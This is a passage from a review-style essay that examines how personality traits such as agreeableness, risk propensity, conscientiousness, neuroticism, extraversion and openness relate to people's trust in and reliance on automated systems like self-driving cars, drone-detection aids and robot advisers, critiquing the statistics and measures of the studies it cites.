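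Counting papers also gives equal weight to different kinds of evidence. The paper by Kraus and colleagues counts as one positive result, although the link they found is indirect. Another of the nine papers used the six-trait HEXACO model instead of the Big Five. The review's samples also came mostly from a few countries, and 30 of the 60 studies that reported a location took place in the United States.

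### A survey in nine countries

In February 2021, Nordhoff and Lehtonen surveyed 9,339 car drivers in Brazil, China, France, Germany, Hungary, Japan, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States about conditionally automated cars. These cars drive themselves in some conditions and let the driver do other things, but the driver must take over when the car signals. The respondents had not driven one, so their answers concern trust before any experience with such cars.

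The survey included both BFI-10 items for agreeableness, but Nordhoff and Lehtonen dropped the one about finding fault with others because it did not fit well enough with the other. That left "generally trusting" as the only measure of agreeableness. In the workforce imagined above, this measure had the highest correlation because it consists entirely of trust. The survey is therefore closer to a test of whether trusting people trust machines than to a test of whether kind or cooperative people do.

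Agreeableness did not predict trust in the cars. With the other four traits in the model, its standardized coefficient was 0.00, and the margin of error for a sample of this size is about ±0.02. The simple correlation was .02, or 0.04% of the variance. The noise in a single-item measure is unlikely to explain this result on its own. If half the variance in answers to the item were random error, a true correlation of .15 would still appear as about .11.

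The wording of the trust items may be a better explanation. Nordhoff and Lehtonen measured trust by how strongly respondents disagreed with two statements, that they would be suspicious of the cars and hesitant about using them. Some people tend to agree with whatever a questionnaire states. They would agree both that they are generally trusting and that they would be suspicious of the cars, which would lower the correlation between agreeableness and trust. The same habit would raise correlations with positively worded items.

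The survey's other correlations fit this suspicion. Agreeableness correlated at .15 with the expectation that the car would make trips safer and more comfortable, which respondents expressed by agreeing with positive statements. It seems odd that trusting people would expect a safer trip but be no less suspicious of the car. The retained items for the other four traits are also positively worded, and each of these traits had a lower correlation with trust than with expected performance, by .11 to .22. The true correlation between agreeableness and trust in these cars may therefore be slightly above .02, though the wording gives no reason to think it is large.

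By contrast, agreeableness correlated at .14 with the intention to use such a car, and Nordhoff and Lehtonen report a direct effect that was positive but below 0.10. Their model also includes indirect effects, each calculated by multiplying the coefficients along its path.

| Route from agreeableness to intention | Coefficients | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Social influence (status and pride) | 0.11 × 0.46 | 0.05 |
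| Expected performance | 0.11 × 0.34 | 0.04 |
| Enjoyment | 0.09 × 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Ability to learn how to use the car | 0.11 × 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Wish to stay engaged in driving | −0.03 × −0.17 | 0.01 |
| Trust | 0.00 × 0.39 | 0.00 |

Together the routes come to about 0.13, and trust adds nothing to that total. People who described themselves as trusting were somewhat more likely to want the car because they expected it to be useful, enjoyable and a source of pride. Some of this may again come from a habit of agreeing with statements, because the intention items are also positively worded. A study that treated the intention to use a machine as a sign of trust would have reported a positive link here, but the trust items show none.

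The average also conceals differences between countries. The next table gives the coefficients of agreeableness for trust and, for comparison, expected performance. An asterisk marks p < .05.

| Country | Trust | Expected performance |
|---|---|---|
| France | 0.14* | 0.17* |
| Brazil | 0.09* | 0.19* |
| United States | 0.05 | 0.12* |
| Germany | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| Russia | −0.01 | 0.15* |
| United Kingdom | −0.02 | 0.09* |
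| Japan | −0.03 | 0.02 |
| Hungary | −0.04 | 0.08* |
| China | −0.10* | 0.08* |

If each country contributed about 1,000 respondents and agreeableness were unrelated to trust, the coefficients for trust would usually fall within 0.06 of zero. Those for France, Brazil and China are outside that range, and not all in the same direction. Researchers who surveyed only French drivers would have concluded from a large sample and a significant result that agreeableness increases trust, while researchers with equally strong evidence from China would have concluded that it reduces trust.

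Earlier research on automated vehicles is similarly divided. Among the studies Nordhoff and Lehtonen review, Sela and Amichai-Hamburger (2023) found that more agreeable people trusted the vehicles more and were more willing to use them, while Zhang and colleagues (2019) found that agreeableness had no influence on trust. National differences might explain some of this disagreement, but the survey cannot establish that they are differences in personality. Although a professional agency translated the questionnaire, Nordhoff and Lehtonen warn that items may still differ in meaning between languages. Because one item represents the whole trait, a small shift in how people understand "generally trusting" could change the sign of a coefficient this close to zero.

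## Willingness to take risks and two opposite predictions

An operator who skips a check takes a risk, regardless of how they view other people. Willingness to take risks might therefore explain reliance on machines more directly than agreeableness does. But it is plausible that risk-takers rely on a machine more than cautious people do, and equally plausible that they rely on it less.

### Risk, perceived risk and risk propensity

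*How Can I Trust You?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025) cites an engineering standard that defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and severity. Risk in this sense does not depend on the operator's character. Following the drone detector's "Clear" is riskier when threats are common, or when missing one loses the operator 100 points instead of 5. Perceived risk is the operator's own estimate, which may be wrong. An operator who believes that a 70% reliable detector is almost perfect perceives hardly any risk in following it.

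Risk propensity is how readily a person accepts the risk they perceive. Rolison (2023), in *The Psychological Drivers of Self-Reported Risk Preference*, describes a model that keeps the two apart. In this model, a person's willingness to do something is

a × expected benefit + b × perceived risk + c,

where b is negative for anyone whom risk deters. Suppose three operators each expect a benefit of 4 from skipping a check, on a scale from 0 to 6, and that a is 1 and c is 0 for all of them.

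| Operator | Perceived risk | b | Willingness to skip the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | −0.50 | 2 |
| B | 2 | −0.50 | 3 |
| C | 4 | −0.25 | 3 |

B and C are equally willing to skip the check, but only C tolerates risk better than A does. B is willing to skip it because B perceives less risk. A researcher who observes only how often the three operators check cannot tell B from C.

Sensation seeking is an appetite for new and intense experiences, for which a person may accept risks. Leaving a drone image unchecked offers no thrill, so a sensation seeker has no special reason to do it, although someone who bores easily might stop checking out of boredom. A first ride in a self-driving car does appeal to a sensation seeker, because it is new. Questionnaires on sensation seeking and willingness to take risks overlap. *General Risk Propensity Scale (GRiPS)* (Zhang, Highhouse and Nye, 2018)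 includes the item "Taking risks makes life more fun," which a sensation seeker would readily endorse.

### Questionnaires and a balloon

Meertens and Lion (2008) introduced the seven-item Risk Propensity Scale in *Measuring an individual's tendency to take risks*. In the version on PsyToolkit, a website for psychological questionnaires and experiments, respondents rate six statements, such as "Safety first" and "I take risks regularly," from 1 ("totally disagree") to 9 ("totally agree"). For the seventh item, they place themselves between "risk avoider" and "risk taker." The score is the average after reversing the ratings for the four cautious statements.

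Meertens and Lion report that answers to the items correlate well with one another and that scores are adequately stable when people retake the test. They also found a moderate to good correlation with a short sensation-seeking scale. However, the items are fairly mixed, with one about health and another about a dislike of not knowing what will happen. Marton, Monzani and colleagues, who gave an Italian translation to 199 people, note that nobody had previously examined whether the seven items measure a single tendency.

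The Domain-Specific Risk-Taking scale (DOSPERT) allows for people who are bold in one area of life and careful in another. Respondents rate how likely they would be to, for example, go skydiving or ride in a taxi without seat belts. Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017), in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, used a version with separate scores for investment, gambling, health, recreation, ethics and social life. None of these domains covers supervising machines, so researchers who study operators have to guess which is closest. Likelihood ratings also mix people's liking for risk with their habits, so *General risk preference comes up short when predicting risk-taking frequency* (2026) asks people how attracted they are to risks in each domain.

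The Balloon Analogue Risk Task, or BART, records behavior instead. Participants press a button to pump up a balloon on a screen and earn points with each pump. They can collect the points and start a new balloon at any time, but they lose that balloon's points if it bursts first, and they do not know when it will burst. More pumps and more burst balloons indicate more risk-taking.

A high number of points in the balloon task does not show that a participant is willing to take risks. Suppose each pump earns one point and a balloon is equally likely to burst at any pump from the 1st to the 107th. A participant who always stops after k pumps then earns an average of k × (107 − k) / 107 points per balloon. Stopping after 53 pumps earns about 27 points, but stopping after either 10 or 97 earns about 9, so a very timid participant and a very reckless one finish with the same average total.

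### How well the measures agree

If these instruments measured the same tendency, people who describe themselves as risk-takers would also pump the balloon further. Frey and colleagues tested for such agreement in 1,507 adults aged 20 to 36, who spent a day in Basel or Berlin completing 39 measures of risk-taking. The measures included attitude questionnaires, behavioral tasks such as the balloon task, and reports of actual risky activities such as smoking and gambling.

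| Measures compared | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Two questionnaires | .20 |
| Two reports of risky activities | .18 |
| Two behavioral tasks | .08 |
| A questionnaire and a report of risky activities | .13 |
| A questionnaire and a behavioral task | .06 |
| A behavioral task and a report of risky activities | .03 |

These values are low for measures that share a name. *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability* (2025) cites the common rules of thumb that measures of the same thing should correlate at .5 or more and that scores from the same measure on two occasions should correlate at about .8. When 109 of the participants returned after six months, their scores from the two occasions correlated on average at .68 for questionnaires and .46 for tasks.

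Frey and colleagues got a much more stable result by extracting a general factor, a statistical summary of what the measures have in common. People's scores on it correlated at .85 over the six months, which is good evidence that risk propensity is a lasting trait. But the factor explained little or none of the variation in the behavioral tasks, so a researcher who uses the balloon task alone may miss the trait.

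*A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in data from 579,114 people and 358 measures. Questionnaires correlated with each other at .41, tasks at .20, and measures of different types at about .1 or less. An estimated 61% of the differences between people on questionnaires was not random error, compared with 25% on tasks. Random error lowers correlations, but it does not seem to be the main reason for the disagreement, since differences in the reliability of measures explained less than 1% of the variation in how well they agreed.

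A more likely reason is that questionnaires and tasks draw on different things. Frey and colleagues suggest that people answer questionnaires by recalling episodes from their lives, whereas a task prompts a response to its particular rules. Rolison cites research in which people explained their answers to a general question about taking risks. They mostly mentioned voluntary acts that could harm them, and rarely monetary gambles, risks that build up slowly or risks that come from outside without any action of their own. An operator who stops checking a detector runs a risk that builds up slowly. Each skipped check is nearly harmless, and the danger comes from doing nothing. Even a reliable questionnaire score may therefore poorly predict whether someone takes this kind of risk.

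Among 297 participants who had completed a personality questionnaire about two years earlier, more agreeable people also scored somewhat lower on the general factor of risk propensity. If a study finds that agreeable operators rely more on a machine and risk-takers rely less, both results may reflect the same effect.

### Why risk-takers might rely more, or less

The prediction that risk-takers rely more on automation assumes that relying on a machine makes an operator vulnerable. Risk-takers accept this vulnerability more readily, so they should rely on a detector more than cautious operators who trust it equally. This is a reason to expect a difference in behavior, but not in stated trust. It also implies that willingness to take risks matters little among operators who think the machine never errs, because they see no risk in relying on it.

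One argument that risk-takers will rely less on automation is that they prefer to act for themselves. Someone who enjoys a challenge, for example, may want to fly the plane rather than leave it to the autopilot. Chen and Zhang (2025), in *The Impact of Automation on Risk-Taking*, report three experiments that bear on this indirectly. A higher level of automation went with less risk-taking and a weaker sense of agency, the feeling of making things happen oneself. The drop in agency statistically accounted for the whole drop in risk-taking, which fits the idea that people take risks more readily when they feel in charge. However, more reliable automation went with more agency and more risk-taking, so automation does not always reduce them. The experiments tested how automation affects risk-taking, so they cannot establish whether risk-takers avoid automation.

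Cautious people may also use a machine as protection, as when a driver who worries about drifting out of the lane switches on lane-keeping. Relying on the machine makes this driver less vulnerable, whereas the argument that risk-takers rely more on automation assumes that reliance makes people more vulnerable.

If missing a threat is much worse than reporting a false one, a cautious drone operator would act on every alarm and also check every "Clear." Operators with higher risk propensity would then show less compliance (acting on alarms) and more reliance (accepting "Clear"). A researcher who combined both responses into a single rate of following the machine could find no relation with risk propensity, because the two effects would cancel out.

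### Which option is the gamble

Suppose a drone operator sees "Clear" from the 70% detector. That verdict is right 75% of the time and a correct answer earns 5 points, so following it blindly earns 3.75 points on average. The table compares this with three alternatives, under different rules for the same task. The payoffs are invented to give every option the same average, so the choice depends on the operator's taste for risk. Risk here means the spread of possible results, measured by the standard deviation.

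| Response to "Clear" | Possible results | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow blindly | 5 points (75%) or 0 (25%) | 3.75 | 2.17 |
| Check, at a fixed cost of 1.25 points | 3.75 points (100%) | 3.75 | 0 |
| Report a threat without checking, with a 15-point reward for catching the detector's miss | 15 points (25%) or 0 (75%) | 3.75 | 6.50 |
| Check, with a 10% chance that the marker drifts away and loses 12.5 points | 5 points (90%) or −7.5 (10%) | 3.75 | 3.75 |

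If the alternative to following the detector is a check that carries a fixed penalty, skipping the check is the riskier choice. Cautious operators check and risk-takers follow the detector, so higher risk propensity goes with more reliance.

If the operator has no time to check and can only follow or override the detector, overriding it is the riskier choice. A risk-taker would override it to try for the 15 points, so higher risk propensity would be associated with less reliance.

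If looking away from the marker can occasionally ruin the tracking task, checking the images is risky. Cautious operators then accept "Clear" and keep their eyes on the marker, while risk-takers look at the images. Operators with higher risk propensity again rely less on the detector, although the detector has not changed. In the real drone task, the marker does drift during a check, which is one possible reason Hidalgo and colleagues found a negative link between risk propensity and blind reliance.

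In each case, the operator's behavior depends on how they see the options. Two operators with the same risk propensity may behave differently because one worries about missing a threat and the other about losing the marker. A study cannot distinguish these explanations if it reports only the sign of a correlation and does not ask participants which option seemed risky to them.

### What studies of the trait have found

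In a 2020 online survey, people with low risk-seeking tendencies trusted autonomous systems more than high risk-seekers did. This fits the idea of the machine as protection, especially since such systems seem harmless to most users. But the survey measured trust, while the argument that risk-takers rely more on automation is about what people do at a given level of trust. A risk-taker could trust a system less than a cautious person does and still leave it running unchecked.

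Surveys on automated cars have produced conflicting results. Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2020) surveyed 647 drivers for *Automated vehicle acceptance in China* and found that sensation seekers were more likely to trust automated vehicles and intended more strongly to adopt them. Drivers higher in openness showed the same pattern, which suggests that sensation seekers were responding to the cars' novelty rather than showing a tolerance for danger. If so, the link should weaken as such cars become ordinary, and it is no reason to expect sensation seekers to skip checks on a warning device they have used for years.

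Another survey linked sensation seeking to lower acceptance of automated vehicles. Its explanation is that sensation seekers have little desire for control and feel that outside forces determine what happens on the road. This explanation contradicts the survey's other results, which linked both characteristics to higher acceptance.

Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, expected risk-takers to see AI as an opportunity and cautious people to see it as a threat. They asked 1,100 people in Germany to judge statements about what AI will do in the next ten years, such as driving cars or making medical diagnoses, and measured risk propensity with one item. A single item can be fairly reliable, since GESIS's one-item *Risk Proneness Short Scale (R-1)* has a test-retest correlation of .76. But Brauner and colleagues report no correlation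 between risk propensity and any of the judgments, so the survey does not support either prediction. Their table of significant correlations includes values as small as .094 for other characteristics, so a sizable relation would probably have appeared there if they tested for one.

These studies all rely on self-reports. In *Critical Personality Aspects for Human-Machine Interaction in highly automated Aviation*, Eschen, Gayraud and Keye-Ehing instead compared the balloon task with behavior in a simulation. Their participants were 156 applicants for aviation careers, with an average age of 20. Each managed one sector of a simplified airspace while an automated partner managed another. The goal was to keep the number of aircraft in each area and on each route close to a target. The two could send each other requests to exchange aircraft, and the participant could accept or reject the partner's.

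Participants who took more risks with the balloon deviated further from the targets in their own sector (r = .27, 95% confidence interval about .04 to .48). Because of a software change, this outcome was available for only 69 participants. Eschen and colleagues report results for the balloon task and six outcomes, and only this one was significant. If risk-taking were unrelated to all six and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would be about 26%. The researchers warn that some of their findings could be due to chance.

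Sensation seeking gave a similar result. Excitement seeking, measured by questionnaire, correlated at .25 with deviations in the participant's own sector and at .28 with deviations in the partner's sector. People high in either trait may therefore work less carefully. Neither trait correlated significantly with accepting or rejecting the automated partner's requests among the 154 participants with available data. In a sample of that size, a correlation must reach about .16 to be significant, so the study could have missed a weak relation but probably not a strong one.

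The simulation could not have revealed overreliance because every request from the automated partner was beneficial, so accepting all of them without thinking was the right choice. A test of whether risk-takers rely too much on automation would need a partner that sometimes makes harmful requests.

### Experiments that change the situation

In other experiments, researchers vary the risk and observe how people respond. Ebinger and colleagues had 40 drivers use a simulated car that drove itself on a highway and let them watch videos during the drive. The low-risk drive was in sunny weather. In the high-risk drive, it rained heavily, the car swerved slightly toward the lane marking four times, and drivers believed they could lose half their payment if they drove badly.

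| Average per driver | Low-risk drive | High-risk drive |
|---|---|---|
| Trust rating (1 to 7) | 5.72 | 3.77 |
| Times the driver took manual control | 1.32 | 3.32 |
| Share of time looking at the video | 42% | 27% |

All three differences were large and statistically significant. They cannot be attributed to perceived danger alone, because a swerving car also gives drivers a reason to think the automation is working less well. Every driver also completed the low-risk drive first, but Ebinger and colleagues argue that this order would have worked against their result, because trust usually grows with use.

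Higher risk does not always make people rely less on automation. Ebinger and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people relied just as much on navigation suggestions when the situation was riskier. Pearson and colleagues (2016) had 126 participants choose the safest route for a military convoy when a human and an automated tool gave conflicting advice. Trust in the human adviser rose with perceived risk, and trust in the automated tool fell as workload increased.

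The driving experiment does not support the prediction that risk-takers rely more, because it compares the same drivers in two situations rather than different drivers in the same situation. Even if danger makes people rely less, it does not follow that people who mind danger more rely less than others. For example, every driver's trust could fall by two points in the rain whether the boldest driver was the most trusting or the least.

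The published means, standard deviations and test statistics imply that drivers' trust ratings in the two drives correlated at roughly .4 to .5, which suggests that drivers differed consistently in how much trust they reported. Risk propensity could be one reason, but Ebinger and colleagues did not measure it, and experience with technology or a habit of giving high ratings could also explain the correlation.

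An experiment could address both questions by measuring risk propensity before changing the situation. In the model that Rolison describes, the situation changes perceived risk and the trait changes b, the weight a person gives to that risk. Suppose heavy rain raises the perceived risk of leaving the car in control from 2 to 5 while the expected benefit stays the same. Willingness falls by 1.5 for a cautious driver with b = −0.50 and by 0.75 for a bolder driver with b = −0.25, so the gap between them grows from 0.5 to 1.25. If leaving the car in control is the risky choice, reliance should therefore drop more among cautious drivers than among bold ones. If cautious drivers instead see the automation as protection against their own mistakes in bad weather, their reliance should drop less than that of bold drivers, or even rise. With only 40 drivers, the correlation between the trait and the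 drop would have to reach about .31 to be significant.

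## The other four Big Five traits

Szalma and Taylor (2011), in *Individual Differences in Response to Automation*, measured all five traits and also varied the task, which can show whether a trait matters more in some situations than in others. Their 161 college students looked for threats in a simulation of an unmanned ground vehicle, on either two or four displays. The automation helping them was either 75% or 95% reliable, and either did or did not adapt well to changes in task demand.

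Task demand had the strongest effects on performance, workload, stress and coping. The automation's reliability and adaptiveness had no direct effect on workload or stress, but they changed how personality traits related to outcomes (an interaction). Most of the relations Szalma and Taylor found between traits and outcomes depended on at least one feature of the task.

More neurotic students generally reported more workload and stress, and performed worse in some conditions. Students who scored higher on the other four traits generally reported less workload and stress. But extraversion and agreeableness were sometimes linked to more worry, frustration and avoidant coping, and sometimes to less. Extraverts, for example, could be more worried than introverts in one condition and less worried in another.

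These outcomes mostly concern how hard and unpleasant the task was, not whether students trusted the automation. According to a later dissertation by Lin, the study found no significant relation between agreement with the automation and extraversion, agreeableness or conscientiousness. Some of the interactions could also be due to chance. Five traits and three task features allow 15 trait-by-task interactions for each outcome. If none were real and the tests were independent, there would still be a 54% chance of at least one significant result.

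### Conscientiousness

A conscientious operator might check an aid more often out of thoroughness, or use it more faithfully because the procedure requires it. Szalma and Taylor expected such an operator to avoid both misuse and disuse when the aid is reliable. If they are right, conscientiousness would predict better judgment about when to rely on an aid, but not necessarily more or less reliance overall.

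Lin (2017), in *The Impact of Automation and Stress on Human Performance in UAV Operation*, had 101 students each manage four simulated drones for an hour. In one main task, they counted the diamonds in an image full of symbols. In the other, they judged whether hostile tanks were marked correctly in a degraded picture to decide whether to authorize a weapon release. An aid recommended an answer in both tasks and was right 80% of the time. Participants also had to deal with 102 minor events, such as status lights and radio calls, in the low-demand condition and 820 in the high-demand condition.

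The table shows how conscientiousness correlated with several outcomes. An asterisk marks p < .05.

| Outcome | Low demand | High demand |
|---|---|---|
| Following the aid, tank task | .06 | −.37* |
| Following the aid, diamond task | −.08 | −.35* |
| Tank pictures never opened | .11 | −.29* |
| Accuracy, tank task | .15 | −.21 |
| Engagement reported afterward | −.07 | .43* |

Under high demand, conscientious participants were more engaged, left fewer pictures unopened and followed the aid less. Lin suggests that they preferred to take charge themselves when the work became difficult. In the tank task, following every recommendation would have produced 80% correct answers, but participants averaged 76%. The lower reliance of conscientious participants therefore looks more like disuse than healthy caution, although their accuracy was not significantly lower.

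Lin's measure of reliance may explain part of the result. For half of the participants, the aid's recommendation took effect unless they chose another answer in time, so an unopened picture apparently counted as following the aid. Conscientious participants would then seem less reliant simply because they opened more pictures. For the other half, an unanswered picture counted as not following the aid, which would make conscientious participants seem more reliant.

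Lin correlated five traits with six performance measures in each of two conditions, for 60 correlations in all. Six were significant, all in the high-demand condition. If personality were unrelated to performance, three would be expected overall and one or two in that condition. The tests were not independent, so this is modest support for the idea that personality matters more when work is demanding.

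Participants' conscientiousness correlated positively with three trust ratings, at between .12 and .19, but none of the correlations was significant. Survey findings are mixed. Chien and colleagues linked conscientiousness to more initial trust in automation, while Karg, Jäger and Asprion (2025), in *Trusting the Machine*, linked it to less trust in AI among business information technology students at a Swiss university.

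Karg and colleagues recruited 114 students and measured each trait with three items. They excluded students with unusable answers or no confirmed experience of generative AI, then eight outliers whose answers had the most influence on the regression. Among the remaining 97, conscientiousness predicted a lower propensity to trust AI (β = −.26, p = .017), controlling for the other four traits. This result may depend on excluding the outliers.

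The two surveys do not necessarily conflict. Karg and colleagues suggest that conscientious people value dependability, which they may not see in current AI systems. A conscientious person could trust an autopilot but doubt a chatbot. If so, conscientiousness would predict how strongly people respond to a system's apparent dependability, and its correlation with trust would be positive for some systems and negative for others.

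### Neuroticism

Neurotic people worry more about what could go wrong, so they may distrust a machine. But they may also doubt their own judgment and let the machine decide. Neuroticism could therefore lower the trust operators report while raising their reliance.

Sharan and Romano (2020), in *The effects of personality and locus of control on trust in humans*, measured both. Their 171 volunteers played ten rounds of a card game in which they saw four numbered cards and guessed whether a fifth would be higher or lower than the fourth. One group played without help. The others saw suggestions that supposedly came from earlier participants or from an AI. The suggestions and the feedback on whether a guess was correct were random.

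Sharan and Romano report that more neurotic participants trusted the suggestions less but were no less likely to follow them. The first result depends on the statistical model. With only the Big Five as predictors, neuroticism did not significantly predict trust ratings (β = −.16, p = .157). It did once the model included locus of control, a person's belief about whether they or outside forces determine what happens to them (β = −.25, p = .032). That model as a whole was not significant, although a smaller one with only neuroticism and locus of control was.

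The contrast between ratings and behavior is even less certain. Neuroticism's correlations with trust ratings (−.162) and with following suggestions (−.165) were almost identical, and neither was significant.

The behavioral measure could hardly have revealed an effect of personality anyway. Participants matched an average of 4.8 of the 10 random suggestions (SD 1.4), close to what would be expected if they had ignored the suggestions completely (mean 5, SD about 1.6). There is therefore little sign that they differed in how readily they followed suggestions, and without such differences a trait has nothing to predict. Following the suggestions also would not have been overreliance in the usual sense, because no strategy could improve on guessing.

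Karg and colleagues found stronger evidence linking neuroticism to lower trust. It was the best predictor of propensity to trust AI in their survey (β = −.29, p = .005), and they cite a 2023 meta-analysis that also found this link. Li and colleagues expected more neurotic drivers to trust a simulated self-driving car less, but they found a correlation of .15 between neuroticism and trust. With 28 drivers, its 95% confidence interval runs from about −.24 to .49, so a moderate relation in either direction is possible.

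In Lin's study, neuroticism was related to distress but not to reliance. It correlated at .49 with distress before the task and at .21 afterward, which suggests that it affected how participants anticipated the work more than how they experienced it. Its correlations with following the aid were between −.16 and .16 across the two tasks and demand conditions. An employer who saw that a trainee was nervous before a first session could easily make the mistake of expecting the trainee to rely on the aid differently from others.

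### Extraversion

Extraversion might matter because of attention as well as sociability. Lin cites research in which extraverts were better at dividing attention between tasks but worse at sustaining it. They might therefore monitor several busy displays well but stop checking one that rarely changes. Li and colleagues expected extraverts to trust automated driving more because it frees them to do something more stimulating than driving.

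They found instead that more extraverted drivers gave lower trust ratings (r = −.39, p = .040). When they controlled for driving experience, the correlation was −.35 and no longer significant. This change is too small to show that driving experience explains the relation, because in a sample of 28 even a slight drop can make a result nonsignificant. Extraverts did not take over the car significantly more often (r = .09), so there is little evidence that their lower trust affected what they did.

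Lin found the reverse, a difference in behavior but not in trust. Extraverts' trust ratings were not significantly different, but they followed the aid less in the tank task under high demand (r = −.34). Under low demand, the correlation was −.06. Two correlations this far apart would occur by chance about 16% of the time in groups of this size, so they are weak evidence that demand activated the trait, as it seemed to do for conscientiousness. For conscientiousness, the same comparison gives about 3%, and Lin's own test of the interaction was significant.

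In *Examining Trust and Reliance in Collaborations between Humans and Automated Agents* (Elson, Derrick and Ligon, 2018), participants judged, with a recommendation from an automated agent, whether two photographs showed the same person. The abstract reports that people low and high in extraversion differed in how much they trusted the agent, but not which group trusted it more. *Quantifying Uncertainty* (Elson and Derrick) describes what appears to be the same experiment, in which 64 participants rated their trust after each of eight rounds.

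Repeated ratings can distinguish people who trust an agent from the start from people who come to trust it. The agent also clearly influenced decisions. On one difficult pair, a pilot group without the agent had split 16 to 16, but 54 of the 64 participants gave the answer that the agent recommended. This result combines all participants, so it does not show whether extraverts followed the agent more or less than introverts did.

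Other results for extraversion are close to zero. Its coefficient was .04 in Karg and colleagues' survey, and it correlated at .11 with trust ratings in the card game. Kraus and colleagues' path models did support a role for extraversion, but mainly through trust in other people, so a small total effect would be consistent with their findings.

### Openness

People high in openness enjoy new experiences, and an intelligent machine is a new experience for many people. They also like to think for themselves, which could make them less willing to leave a task to automation. Szalma and Taylor expected that open operators might find very reliable automation boring but might also be less prone to misuse it.

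The driving simulator study by Li and colleagues offers the most detailed evidence. During the 50-kilometer drive, participants did sums on a tablet while the car drove itself. They met 24 emergencies, such as pedestrians crossing the road or a car braking sharply ahead. They knew the car might fail to respond and that they should take over if they expected it to fail. An eye tracker recorded how often they looked at the road, mirrors and steering wheel.

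| Measure | Correlation with openness |
|---|---|
| Trust rating after the drive | −.53 |
| How often the driver looked up to monitor | .49 |
| Share of time spent monitoring | .39 |
| How often the driver took over | .45 |
| How early the driver took over | .41 |

All five correlations were significant and consistent with one another, but they are not independent, because they come from the same 28 people and the two takeover measures correlated at .94. The 95% confidence interval for the trust rating runs from about −.75 to −.20, so the relation is unlikely to be zero but could be much weaker than the reported correlation.

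The payment rules help show whether the less open drivers relied too much on the automation. At most two of the 24 emergencies would cause an accident if the driver did nothing, and each accident cost the driver 5 of a possible 50 yuan. Ignoring an emergency therefore cost up to 0.42 yuan on average, while taking over cost nothing. Drivers took over in only 40% of emergencies. Unless they found taking over a considerable effort, most drivers probably took over too rarely, and the open drivers came closer to the best strategy.

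Li and colleagues suggest that open drivers were bored because the car took away the challenge of driving and the sums were too easy to replace it, but they did not measure boredom. Boredom would also explain the takeovers better than the trust ratings, since bored drivers may want to drive even if they don't think the car is unreliable.

*Decision-making with a Humanoid Robot Partner* (Elson, Merino and Derrick) also found less trust among open people, though the paper contradicts itself. Students ranked items by their usefulness for surviving in a desert, then discussed the ranking with a humanoid robot whose answers came from survival experts. Openness correlated at −.28 with trust in the robot, and the discussion section tries to explain the lower trust. The abstract, however, suggests that open people may trust the robot more. So does the abstract of *Trusting a Humanoid Robot* (Elson,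 Derrick and Ligon, 2020), which describes a similar experiment.

One possible cause is the personality questionnaire, on which 1 meant "strongly agree" and 5 "strongly disagree." Without a correction, a high score would indicate low openness. But the other results suggest that the researchers corrected for this. The students averaged 3.72 on agreeableness, almost the same as the 3.70 in Sharan and Romano's sample, where 5 meant strong agreement. If the scores were uncorrected, the students would have described themselves as unusually disagreeable. The lower-trust reading is therefore more likely correct.

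Several surveys link openness to more trust or more favorable attitudes, including Zhang, Tao and colleagues' survey of Chinese drivers. Li and colleagues found the opposite. Karg and colleagues cite a study in which openness was associated with attitudes toward AI in a Chinese sample but not in a German one, but nationality is unlikely to explain Li and colleagues' result because their participants were also Chinese.

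A better explanation may be whether people had used the system. Most drivers who answer surveys about automated vehicles are imagining them, and open people may find the idea attractive. Participants in the simulator and robot experiments used a particular machine, and curiosity could lead open people to examine its output more closely and find more to doubt. A study could test this by measuring the same people's trust before and after use, to see whether open people start with more trust and lose more of it.

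### Can a trait have one fixed effect?

The next table compares how the four traits relate to stated trust in five studies. The figures for Karg and colleagues are standardized coefficients from a model that includes the other traits, and the rest are correlations. An asterisk marks results that the researchers report as significant.

| Study | Conscientiousness | Neuroticism | Extraversion | Openness |
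|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues (self-driving car) | −.24 | .15 | −.39* | −.53* |
| Lin (drone aid) | .19 | .07 | −.02 | −.11 |
| Sharan and Romano (card game) | .02 | −.16 | .11 | .02 |
| Elson and colleagues (robot) | .02 | −.09 | −.04 | −.28* |
| Karg and colleagues (AI in general) | −.26* | −.29* | .04 | .17 |

Every trait has both positive and negative values, but sampling error could explain some of these changes in direction. If a trait's true correlation with trust were the same in the first four studies, sampling error alone would produce differences this large about 2% of the time for openness, about 12% for extraversion, and about 25% for conscientiousness and neuroticism. Adding Karg and colleagues' coefficients, treated as correlations, lowers the figure for conscientiousness to about 2%. The evidence that the true correlation varies is therefore fairly good for openness,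 weaker for conscientiousness, and poor for extraversion.

A relation can also vary in strength without reversing. In Lin's tank task, a participant one standard deviation higher in conscientiousness followed the aid about 3.1 percentage points less often under high demand and 0.5 points more often under low demand. The second figure is not significantly different from zero, so these data show a relation under high demand but no clear reversal under low demand. The average across the two conditions is a drop of 1.3 points, which doesn't describe the result in either condition. A study with a different mix of easy and demanding work would find a different average, even if its participants responded to each kind of work in the same way.

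Elson, Merino and Derrick explain such differences with trait activation theory, which holds that a trait affects behavior only when the situation contains a cue relevant to it. A flood of minor events might be such a cue for conscientiousness, because it gives a diligent person more to keep up with. To test the theory, researchers would have to predict beforehand which task brings out the trait and in which direction it affects behavior, since almost any pattern of correlations would fit if they identified the cue only after seeing the results.

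Such a test needs many participants. If a trait correlated with reliance at .15 in one task and −.15 in another, a study would need about 175 people in each task to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Lin had about 50 in each demand condition, and Szalma and Taylor had about 40 for each combination of reliability and number of displays.

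## From stated trust to what operators do

Accidents depend on what operators do, but many studies of personality measure only how much trust people report. Using these studies to predict behavior requires assuming, usually without saying so, that a trait that raises reported trust also changes behavior. Without that assumption, an employer who learns that agreeable people give a detector higher trust ratings cannot infer whether they will look at the images.

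In Lee and See's account, trust guides reliance but does not completely determine it, so operators' stated trust may not predict what they do. Even if it does, the relationship may be too weak to matter if trust is only one of many influences on their behavior.

### Trust between people

Alarcon and colleagues (2018) tested the premise for trust between people. According to Sharan and Romano, the study examined beliefs about another person, intentions to depend on that person, and actual behavior. The Big Five traits predicted the beliefs and intentions but not the behavior. Propensity to trust, a person's general tendency to trust others, predicted all three.

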